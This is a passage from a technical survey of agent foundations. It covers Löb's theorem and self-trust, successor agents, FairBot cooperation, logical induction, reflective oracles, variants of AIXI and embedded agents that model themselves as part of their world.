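| 6 | $\Box\psi$ | first fact |
| 7 | $\varphi$ | steps 4 and 6 |

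*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the same proof outside arithmetic, to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. These logics have the same three properties (the third is the KK principle), and the paper shows that they become inconsistent once their language allows self-referring sentences. Logics of knowledge also have the truth axiom $K\varphi\to\varphi$ for every $\varphi$, so Löb's theorem makes every $\varphi$ provable. Logics of belief lack that axiom, but they become inconsistent because they assume an agent never believes a contradiction. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

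Partition models avoid the problem because they contain no event that holds exactly when the agent doesn't know it. Suppose $E$ were such an event for the robot on the eight-cell track. If $E$ held throughout a block, the robot would know $E$ there, so $E$ would be false there. If $E$ failed anywhere in a block, the robot wouldn't know $E$ in that block, so $E$ would be true throughout it. Both cases are contradictory, so no set of states can be $E$.

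### Trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to an agent that builds another agent. Suppose agent A acts only when it has proved in $T$ that its action will satisfy a goal $G$, such as never letting a reactor overheat. It considers handing control to a faster agent B, which follows the same rule with the same $T$.

A can read B's program, so it can prove that B will take an action $b$ only after proving that $b$ satisfies the goal, which gives $b\to\Box(b\to G)$. To approve B, it needs $b\to G$ for every action B might take. The missing step is

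$$\Box(b\to G)\to(b\to G),$$

and by Löb's theorem $T$ proves this only for actions for which it already proves $b\to G$. A would therefore have to check all of B's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building B. The same difficulty arises if B is simply A tomorrow.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this the Vingean principle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why it is harder to justify giving a successor general permission to act than to justify a single action. The agent must affirm every judgement the successor might make, but it can't even affirm that its own reasoning is sound.

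One remedy is for A to use a stronger system than B. Let $T_1$ be $T$ with the added axiom that $T$ is consistent. Suppose the reactor is a deterministic machine, so that a finite calculation would reveal any overheating. If $T$ proved that the reactor never overheats and it did overheat, the calculation would give a proof of the overheating in $T$, so $T$ would be inconsistent. An agent that uses $T_1$ can therefore trust a successor that uses $T$ on claims of this kind. But each successor has a weaker system than the agent that built it. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, added to $T$ one after another, can have a line of ten successors, and the last can't approve another.

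Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, proves that no infinite sequence of agents can exist in which each totally endorses the next. One agent totally endorses another if it knows a program that lists everything the other knows, and knows that the other is truthful. Alexander ranks agents by the ordinals they can describe. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond infinity, and no sequence of them can decrease forever. An agent that totally endorses another can write a program that prints all the other's ordinal descriptions, and this program describes a larger ordinal than any of them. The endorser therefore always ranks higher, so an infinite sequence of total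 endorsements would require ranks that decrease forever. If the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequences are truthful and know each other's programs, they must be justifying something weaker than total endorsement.

Alexander takes his theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines keep designing more intelligent machines. This inference requires a further assumption, since a designer can build a machine without being able to prove that everything the machine concludes is true.

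*Paradoxes of rational agency* also mentions the option of letting an agent rewrite only part of its own program. The agent never has to approve changes to the protected part, but it can't improve that part either.

Unlimited trust would also cause problems, as Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox illustrates. Suppose the goal is that someone presses a button on some future day, and each day's agent accepts whatever its successor can prove. Today's agent can reason that it is safe to wait, because tomorrow's agent will either press the button or make sure a later one does. If every later agent reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button.

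### Proofs with a maximum length

Real agents can search only for proofs up to some length. Let $\Box_k\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters. For any fixed $k$, $T$ can prove $\Box_k\varphi\to\varphi$ for every $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ has such a proof, $T$ proves $\varphi$; otherwise, $T$ can confirm that none exists by checking every string of up to $k$ characters. With 50 symbols and $k = 1{,}000$, there are about $10^{1{,}699}$ strings to check. In the 1980s Pavel Pudlák found far shorter proofs of the related claim that no contradiction has a proof of up to $k$ characters, but he also showed that their length must grow with $k$.

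A reasoner can therefore vouch for its proofs up to a given length, but Löb's theorem returns when it tries to vouch for all lengths at once. In Critch's version, $p(k)$ is a sentence with a number $k$ in it, and $f(k)$ is the limit on proof length:

$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\big), \text{ then } \vdash \forall k>\hat{k}\;\, p(k)$$

for some threshold $\hat{k}$. The proof follows the table above and counts characters at each step. Joining a proof of $A\to B$ with one of $A$ adds a constant number of characters. Proving that a proof exists may take more characters than the proof itself, by an amount that depends on the coding. Even writing down $k$ takes about $\log_2 k$ characters. The theorem holds if $f(k)$ grows fast enough to cover these costs, and with an efficient coding, anything that grows faster than every multiple of $\log k$ will do.

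Critch uses the theorem to show how programs that read each other's code can cooperate. In his prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so defecting is better whatever the other player does. An earlier proposal was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but adding a comment to one copy is enough to make both defect. Critch's FairBot instead searches for a proof, at most $k$ characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

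Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when their search limit $k$ is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other and one would expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked either predicted the wrong outcome or gave an invalid argument. Let $p(k)$ be the sentence that two FairBots with limit $k$ cooperate. From the program alone, $T$ can prove that if $p(k)$ has a proof within the limit, each FairBot will find one and cooperate, making $p(k)$ true. This is the theorem's premise, so for large enough $k$ the proof exists and both cooperate. The argument works because FairBot's program makes $p(k)$ true when it finds a proof, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not make the hypothesis true in this way.

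Critch proves that any two programs, identical or not, cooperate if each is written to do so when it finds a proof that the other will, provided that both allow longer proofs for longer opponents. With an efficient coding, an extra allowance of more than $6\ell^2$ characters is enough for an opponent of length $\ell$, which is more than six million for an opponent of length 1,000. A program that cooperates only when it finds such a proof can never be exploited, as long as $T$ proves nothing false. But Critch limits only the length of the proofs, and the time needed to search them all grows exponentially with that length. The theorem also guarantees that the threshold $\hat{k}$ exists but does not give its size.

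### Probabilities known only within intervals

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that successful AI systems rely on statistics, not logic, and that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations because they depend on assumed prior probabilities. This objection doesn't affect Löb's theorem in pure mathematics, but it is a good reason to ask what happens when an agent gives probabilities instead of proofs.

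Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation, also from 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The proof uses the second of the three facts about provability, which fails if "$T$ proves $A$" is replaced by "the agent gives $A$ a probability of at least 99 per cent". An agent that gives 99 per cent to both $A$ and $A\to B$ may give $B$ only 98 per cent.

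Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 how much a system of probabilities can then know about itself. Their reflection principle is that for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$a<P(\varphi)<b \quad\text{implies}\quad P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1,$$

where $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ is the code number of $\varphi$. If the system gives $\varphi$ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001. They proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle and gives every theorem of $T$ a probability of 1.

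Let $\lambda$ be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.5". If $P(\lambda)$ were 0.4, the system would be certain that $P(\lambda)$ is below 0.5 and therefore that $\lambda$ is true, so $P(\lambda)$ would be 1. If $P(\lambda)$ were 0.6, the system would be certain that $P(\lambda)$ is above 0.5 and therefore that $\lambda$ is false, so $P(\lambda)$ would be 0. The same argument excludes every value except 0.5.

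$P(\lambda)$ can consistently equal one half only because the intervals are open. The system is certain that $P(\lambda)$ lies within any given tolerance of one half, such as between 0.499 and 0.501, but it gives even odds on whether $P(\lambda)$ is below one half. If it knew the exact value, it would know that $P(\lambda)$ was not below one half, so it would be certain that $\lambda$ was false, and then no value of $P(\lambda)$ would be consistent.

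This result is about what is possible in principle. No program can compute such probabilities, even roughly. If one could, it would give a high probability to every provable sentence and a low one to every refutable sentence, and no program can separate the two in all cases.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirement that the probabilities be coherent from the start, which lets a program compute them. The reasoner gives every sentence $\varphi$ a probability $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ on each day $n$ and revises it as a separate process slowly publishes theorems. The probability is also the price of a share in $\varphi$, which is worth \$1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing otherwise. If the probability is 40 per cent, anyone can buy or sell a share for 40 cents.

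Traders try to profit from the prices, using strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time and that depend continuously on those prices. We calculate a trader's wealth on day $n$ under every assignment of truth values that the theorems published by then haven't ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

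Suppose that shares in $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$ together cost 90 cents. A trader that buys both makes 10 cents whichever is true, and could repeat this every day, so a logical inductor's prices for the two must approach a total of \$1. If remote digits of π are too hard to compute, and the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader that sells a share for each digit makes about 10 cents per share on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents. The algorithm admits more and more traders, gives each a limited budget, and sets each day's prices so that the traders together can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

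Garrabrant and colleagues derive all the properties of a logical inductor from this one criterion. Several of these properties concern the reasoner's knowledge of its own reliability.

The reasoner's beliefs about the consistency of $T$ fit Gödel's theorem. For any computable limit on proof length, however fast it grows with $n$, the reasoner's probability that no proof within the limit reaches a contradiction approaches 1. But if $T$ neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, the probability the reasoner gives to $T$ being consistent settles strictly between 0 and 1. The proof that this probability stays above 0 uses a trader that starts with \$1 and buys shares that pay \$1 if $T$ is consistent. It spends 50 cents on a share once the price is below one half, 25 cents on another once the price is below one quarter, and so on. If the price fell to 0, the trader would own an unlimited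 number of shares, each possibly worth \$1, while risking only its original dollar. A similar argument shows that the probability stays below 1.

The introspection theorem resembles the reflection principle. If the probability a reasoner assigns to a sentence today is more than a small margin away from both ends of an interval, the reasoner knows with near certainty whether that probability lies inside the interval. The theorem guarantees nothing closer to the ends, but the margin and the remaining doubt both shrink over time.

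Now let $\lambda_n$ be the sentence "on day $n$, the price of this sentence is below one half". If its price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer makes 60 cents. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and a seller makes 60 cents. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would profit at every price. But strategies must be continuous, so a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones has to pass through a price at which it does neither. The algorithm can set its price there. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

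$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\lambda_n)=\tfrac12.$$

On any particular day the price is a definite number, perhaps 0.4999, so $\lambda_n$ is either true or false. Someone who calculated the price to four decimal places would know which, but the reasoner stays close to even odds.

In both theories, self-knowledge is consistent because its precision is limited. The system can know its own probability to within any fixed tolerance (given enough time, in the second theory), but it can't always know which side of a boundary the probability is on. Reflective oracles rely on the same imprecision when they answer at random at an exact threshold. Unlike the limit set by the robot's coarse sensor, this one can't be removed with a better instrument, because a reasoner that could act on its exact probability for $\lambda$ would contradict itself, whatever that probability was.

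Under the theorems on self-trust, the reasoner's current probability for a sentence comes to match the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. Suppose it now gives $\varphi$ a probability of 0.6 and expects to settle on either 0.9 or 0.2 after more thought. It must then give 0.9 a chance of about 57 per cent, because $0.57\times0.9+0.43\times0.2\approx0.6$. The reasoner also defers to its later opinions. If it supposes that its probability for $\varphi$ will be above 0.9 on some later day, its current probability for $\varphi$ given that supposition is at least about 0.9.

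A logical inductor's trust in its later prices rests on the threat of exploitation, since some trader could profit without limit if those prices were predictably wrong. An agent that acts only on proofs can't reason this way about its successor, because it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the inductor's trust as strong trust in its own reasoning process, but it is strong only in the long run. It covers only later stages of the same process, so it doesn't extend to a successor with a different program.

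The criterion guarantees nothing about a reasoner's beliefs on any particular day. A logical inductor remains one if its probabilities are changed on finitely many days, so it could be certain of a falsehood for the first billion days and still qualify. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate a temporary error with a reasoner that, on day 17, gives "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" a probability of 0.12 but $\psi$ alone only 0.01. By the usual formula, the probability of $\varphi$ given $\psi$ would be 1,200 per cent. They acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, that its known rates of convergence are poor, and that it doesn't decide what to think about. They call it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It also keeps needing more memory, so it isn't a bounded agent. Later work on bounded inductive agents applies a similar test to choices.

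### Trust between an agent's own decisions

Demski and colleagues revisit the problem of successors for agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. One decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent trusts its later selves to keep that property.

The agents that Demski and colleagues study follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations. One version chooses a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. A robot that rewires itself then does no better than one that only pretends to and afterwards behaves as the rewired robot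 would. The agent therefore never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and no decision has to rely on another.

The other version chooses each action separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it believes its other choice is red with probability $q$, green is worth $10(1-q)$ dollars and red is worth $5q$, so it presses red whenever $q$ is above two thirds. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

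Demski and colleagues prove that this version has no reason to modify itself if there are no such traps. They admit that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. A weaker assumption, which they call faith in joint argmax, is roughly that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice to its own maximisation as by fixing it now. The agent can hold this belief without knowing what it will choose, as the Vingean principle requires.

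Even this assumption is too strong for a bounded agent, which may misjudge what its later calculation will produce. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the assumption to be wrong by $\varepsilon$. The error carries through the proof without growing, so no self-modification can look better than the alternatives by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is worth 5 cents, the agent might still rewrite itself for an expected gain of 4 cents. This incentive disappears only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, uniformly over all the later choices it could modify. The note does not prove that any particular agent's error will shrink this way.

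## Agents that model themselves as part of the world

A reasoner can trust its own probabilities as long as it knows them only to within a margin. An agent faces a further problem because it must predict a world that contains its own choices, and often other agents who are trying to predict those choices. AIXI can't consider such a world if one of the other agents is also AIXI.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

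AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities are lower semicomputable: a program can approach each probability from below by printing estimates that never fall, though nobody can tell how far below the true value they still are. A weighted sum of such estimates never falls either, so the mixture AIXI uses for its predictions is also lower semicomputable.

AIXI's choices are harder to compute. To choose between two actions, it must know which has the higher expected reward. The estimates for both keep rising, so which one is higher can change many times, and a program whose estimates can only rise can't lower a probability it has given to the wrong action. If the two expected rewards are equal, the order of the estimates may never stop changing. Guesses about the chosen action are therefore guaranteed to settle only for a version of AIXI that accepts any action close enough to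 the best. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that exact AIXI isn't even limit-computable.

A world that contains two copies of AIXI is thus missing from both agents' hypotheses, so the theorem that their predictions converge to the truth doesn't apply. Adding AIXI to its own list of hypotheses doesn't help, because the longer list changes the agent's predictions, which can change its best actions. The agent that takes those new actions may again be missing from the list.

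In game theory, the grain of truth problem is to find a class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe that their opponents' strategies come from the same class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a small solution that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found in 1993 for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in their class cooperates until a fixed round or until either player defects, then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to stop cooperating at round 50 does best to stop at round 49, and that strategy is also in the class. But the class contains no strategy that forgives a defection, and it works only for one game that both players already know.

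### Matching pennies between two programs

The conflict arises even with unlimited computing power, as *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows with the game of matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails. Even wins a dollar if the pennies match, and Odd wins it if they differ. Both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time, and each knows the other's source code, which Kleene's theorem makes possible.

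Suppose Even and Odd could predict each other perfectly. If Even is going to show heads, Odd knows this and shows tails. But Even knows that too, so it shows tails instead. None of the four outcomes is stable, because in each the loser could have foreseen the result and switched.

If each player tries to predict the other's choice by running the other's program, Even simulates Odd simulating Even, and so on forever, so neither ever shows a penny. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, doesn't help, because the opponent also uses the oracle and so isn't an ordinary program.

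Classical game theory avoids the problem by letting players randomise. If both show heads with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. However, the theory needs a list of the players in addition to its description of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a model in which a player is an ordinary part of the world, like a rock or a cloud.

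### Reflective oracles

Their solution is an oracle that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program $M$, which returns 0 or 1 and may toss coins, and a probability $p$. It asks whether $M$ returns 1 with probability above $p$. The oracle $O$ is reflective if it satisfies two conditions:

$$\Pr(M=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(O(M,p)=1)=1,\qquad \Pr(M=1)<p \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(O(M,p)=0)=1.$$

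If $M$ returns 1 with probability exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns the opposite of the oracle's answer. Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the program returns 1 with probability $1-x$. If $x$ were below one half, the program would return 1 more than half the time, and the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty. If $x$ were above one half, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty. Both cases are contradictions, so $x$ must be exactly one half. If the program used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, because the program would then return 1 exactly 30 per cent of the time.

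Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies both conditions for every query at once. An agent can use it to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the utilities of their outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that works out both outcomes and returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}.$$

The program's average probability of returning 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle on whether this probability is above one half, and takes the action the oracle returns. Suppose action 0 earns \$20, with utility 1, and action 1 earns \$15, with utility 0.75. The program returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent earns \$20. The agent decides with a single oracle call and never runs the program itself, so it always finishes, and other agents can safely include it in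 their models of the world.

In matching pennies, suppose Odd shows heads with probability $y$. Even's expected winnings are $y$ dollars from heads and $1-y$ from tails, so its program returns 1 with probability $y$. Even therefore shows heads if $y$ is above one half and tails if $y$ is below it. Odd does the reverse, based on Even's probability of showing heads. These choices are consistent only if both probabilities are one half, which is the Nash equilibrium.

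In every finite game, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies the two conditions for their queries, and each Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. Many games have several equilibria. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random, and the oracle's answers determine which of these happens. The drivers agree only because they consult the same oracle, so they might collide if they consulted different ones.

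### Computing an oracle in the limit

The original existence proof gave no way to compute the oracle's answers. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can print guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues extend this work. The strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can follow include every computable strategy and the best responses of players who are unsure which strategies in this same class their opponents are using. This solves the grain of truth problem for a very large class of strategies. If such players repeat a known game and observe each other's moves, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

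When the players don't know the game, a false belief that exploring is dangerous can prevent them from learning it. Wyeth and colleagues therefore have each player draw one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, act as if it were true for a while, and then draw again. This method, called Thompson sampling, makes each player's strategy close to a best response with a probability that approaches 1. The players don't need to know at the start that they have opponents.

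Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such results. Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered a game of matching pennies with a small random amount added to each player's payoffs. Rational players randomise only when heads and tails are exactly equally good, which is almost never the case after the random change. The players then stop randomising, so they must either fail to predict each other or pass up an easy win.

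Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many games, so it excludes changes by an arbitrary real number. They add that the oracle can create exact ties. It sets the probabilities assigned to programs that run forever without answering. These probabilities affect the players' beliefs, so the oracle can adjust them until heads and tails have exactly equal value. The reply removes the contradiction, but it relies on the oracle to produce a tie that nothing in a player's own reasoning brings about.

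Wyeth and colleagues themselves doubt that separate players would share an oracle, though they suggest the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is also easier to defend for one agent that uses its own oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

### Three successors to AIXI

Reflective AIXI plans as AIXI does, but its hypotheses are environments that a program with a reflective oracle can simulate, including ones that contain other reflective AIXI agents. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) considers this an excellent approach, partly because an agent with a limit-computable oracle could improve its answers for as long as it kept computing. The paper's main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the agent would treat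 improvements to itself, since it would gain nothing from a faster processor.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It chooses the action that looks best, assuming it will then act as its self-model predicts. If it expects to play the rest of a chess game badly, it still picks the best move given those expectations, and this move is often better than the one its self-model predicted. The agent updates its self-model on these better moves, so it expects to play the rest of the game better, and its next choice can improve again.

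Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour although it looks only one step ahead. One assumption is that its own policy is among those it considers. Catt and colleagues didn't construct a class of policies for which this is true, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using reflective oracles. The convergence proof also assumes a technical condition on how the agent would behave after histories that its own policy avoids, and nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments meets it.

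Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, is the most direct attempt to put AIXI inside its world. It treats actions and percepts (observations and rewards) as one sequence and predicts all of it with the usual mixture of programs, without an oracle. The three agents differ in what they model and in what they learn from their own actions.

| Agent | What it has beliefs about | Is its own action evidence about the world? | How it plans |
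|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | environments, including other agents of its kind | no | over the whole future |
| Self-AIXI | environments and, separately, its own policy | no | one step, then relies on its self-model |
| Joint AIXI | one sequence of actions and percepts | yes | over the whole future |

Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes them correctly. To find the worst that could happen, Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions in a world with two actions, 0 and 1, where the percept always copies the action. They show that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the next percept being a copy doesn't converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture can't fail like this, because one of its hypotheses is that percepts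 copy actions, and a Bayesian mixture never predicts much worse than any of its hypotheses.

Normalising the mixture partly remedies this failure. Some programs in the mixture stop printing, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If they are 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the missing 0.6 is the probability that the sequence ends there. Normalising divides both by their sum, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that a normalised joint mixture learns to predict the percepts of every deterministic environment that goes on forever, even when an adversary chooses the actions.

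Normalising the two probabilities changes their total but not their ratio. So even in the bad sequence, the original predictor must eventually assign a far higher probability to a correct copy than to a wrong one. Its mistake is that it never stops assigning a substantial probability to the sequence ending. This could still distort the agent's choices, because the agent expects no reward after the end and might wrongly assign one action a higher probability than another of ending the sequence.

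The theorem doesn't show that joint AIXI fails in practice, because the bad sequence is uncomputable and joint AIXI might never choose those actions. No one has shown that the normalised version succeeds when the environment is random, which Wyeth and Hutter think unlikely.

### Predicting oneself and the world together

Meulemans and colleagues developed the joint approach much further in November 2025. Their hypotheses are universes. A universe $\lambda$ describes how the agent acts as well as how everything else responds. The agent starts with a prior $w(\lambda)$, and after a history $h$ and its own next action $a$ it predicts the percept $e$ with

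$$\rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a).$$

AIXI's formula has the weight $w(\lambda\mid h)$ instead, because AIXI doesn't treat its latest action as evidence about which environment it is in. The new agent does, so it assigns more probability to universes in which it was likely to take that action.

Meulemans and colleagues make two main assumptions. The first, a "grain of truth", is that the agent's mixture gives every history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the true universe gives it. The second, a "grain of uncertainty", is that the agent gives every possible history a probability above zero. Without the second assumption, the agent couldn't work out what would follow an action that it was certain it would never take.

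The grain of truth is a stronger requirement here than for an agent outside its world. The true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's prior and its method of planning. Changing the prior can therefore change the universe that the prior has to include, whereas changing an astronomer's prior doesn't change a star's orbit.

If both assumptions hold, the agent's predictions of its own future actions and percepts converge with probability 1 to those of the true universe. That is, the largest difference, over all future events, between the agent's probability and the true one shrinks to zero. This holds even if other agents in the same universe are learning too, a case that ordinary learning theory often excludes because those agents' behaviour keeps changing.

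To satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle construction to universes. They also prove the existence of an alternative they call a reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor.

### Cooperation between similar agents

An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. The payoffs are the same as in Critch's game between programs.

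The same reasoning works when the agent only suspects that the other player is similar. Suppose it has these beliefs before it chooses:

| Universe | Prior | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 0.4 | 2 |
| both defect | 0.4 | 1 |
| only the agent cooperates | 0.1 | 0 |
| only the agent defects | 0.1 | 3 |

If the agent cooperates, only the two universes in which it cooperates remain possible, and the other player cooperates with probability 0.8. The agent's expected payoff is $0.8\times2=1.6$. If it defects, the other player also defects with probability 0.8, and the agent's expected payoff is $0.8\times1+0.2\times3=1.4$, so it cooperates. An agent that didn't treat its choice as evidence would put the chance of the other player cooperating at one half whatever it did. It would defect, because it would expect 2 from defecting and 1 from cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation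 is better whenever the agent is more than 75 per cent sure that the other player will match its choice.

Meulemans and colleagues measure this link by the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, which is about 0.28 bits in the example. They argue that a prior favouring simple universes always creates such a link. If describing an agent takes 10,000 bits, describing a universe with two copies of it takes those bits plus a short instruction to use them twice, while describing one with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 20,000. On average over the prior, an agent whose beliefs include these links predicts at least as well as one that treats its policy and its environment as independent. However, this average uses the agent's own prior, so it doesn't guarantee better predictions for an agent that is wrong about how similar others are.

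The calculation relies on evidential decision theory, in which an agent prefers the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice does not affect the other player's, so defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule because it allows new forms of cooperation and because it resembles the way current AI models predict what comes next from what came before. These are reasons to want such agents and to expect them, respectively, but neither answers the causal theorists' objection.

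The convergence theorem doesn't settle the matter either. As the agent learns its own habits, it becomes almost certain what it will do, so it has little evidence about what would happen if it acted differently. An agent that always cooperates gets no evidence about what a similar player would do if the agent defected. The grain of uncertainty ensures that the agent has some belief about this, but the belief may be wrong.

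Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in repeated games where players see each other's moves, their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. Cooperation can be such an equilibrium, but permanent defection can be one too, if each agent believes that cooperating would not stop the other from defecting.

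### Agents with limited resources

An agent can therefore have consistent beliefs about a world that contains it, despite the self-reference. But the agents that do this are not bounded, because they compare infinitely many programs and use an oracle whose answers can at best be computed as the limit of a series of guesses, with no indication of when the guesses have stopped changing.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring took the opposite approach in 2012, by starting from limited resources. In the model that Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe, the environment stores the agent's program, runs it, and can alter or destroy it. A designer chooses only the initial program $\pi_1$, which may have at most $\ell$ bits. The best choice is

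$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\ell}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\Pi^{\ell}$ is the set of programs of at most $\ell$ bits, and $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent's part of the world at time $t$. The environment $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state, $u$ is the utility of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to utility at time $t$. The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations, since both are changes in the world. It also needs no limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

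Orseau and Ring illustrate the model with the Game of Life. With $\ell=10{,}000$, the designer sets the initial colours of a 100-by-100 square of cells. The utility is 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives somewhere in the world, and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside the square and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it might need to contain something that detects and avoids gliders.

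The model doesn't require the agent to represent itself. The designer compares all possible squares by how well they do, and the best one may or may not contain a self-model. This is a reasonable way to avoid the paradoxes, but it moves the unlimited computation from the agent to the designer. Even with 10,000 cells, the designer must compare $2^{10{,}000}$ squares and needs probabilities for everything that might happen to each. Orseau and Ring admit that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in.

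Wyeth and Hutter raise a different objection. They accept that the model seems to include every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. It doesn't specify where the agent ends. After the first step, the heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment may disappear. Orseau and Ring see this as an advantage, since it lets them ask what makes something an agent and what it means for one to die. But the model leaves those questions open and provides no general principle for designing a good program.

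Bill Hibbard's self-modelling agent, from *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, records its actions and observations, calculates how much utility followed each action, and learns a finite model that predicts this value for its next action. The utility that followed each action depended partly on how the agent behaved afterwards, so the model accounts for the agent's abilities without simulating them. The agent can also learn how its results depend on its computing resources. For example, chess programs generally play better when they search deeper, so their results at several depths give a rough estimate of how well they would play with a deeper search.

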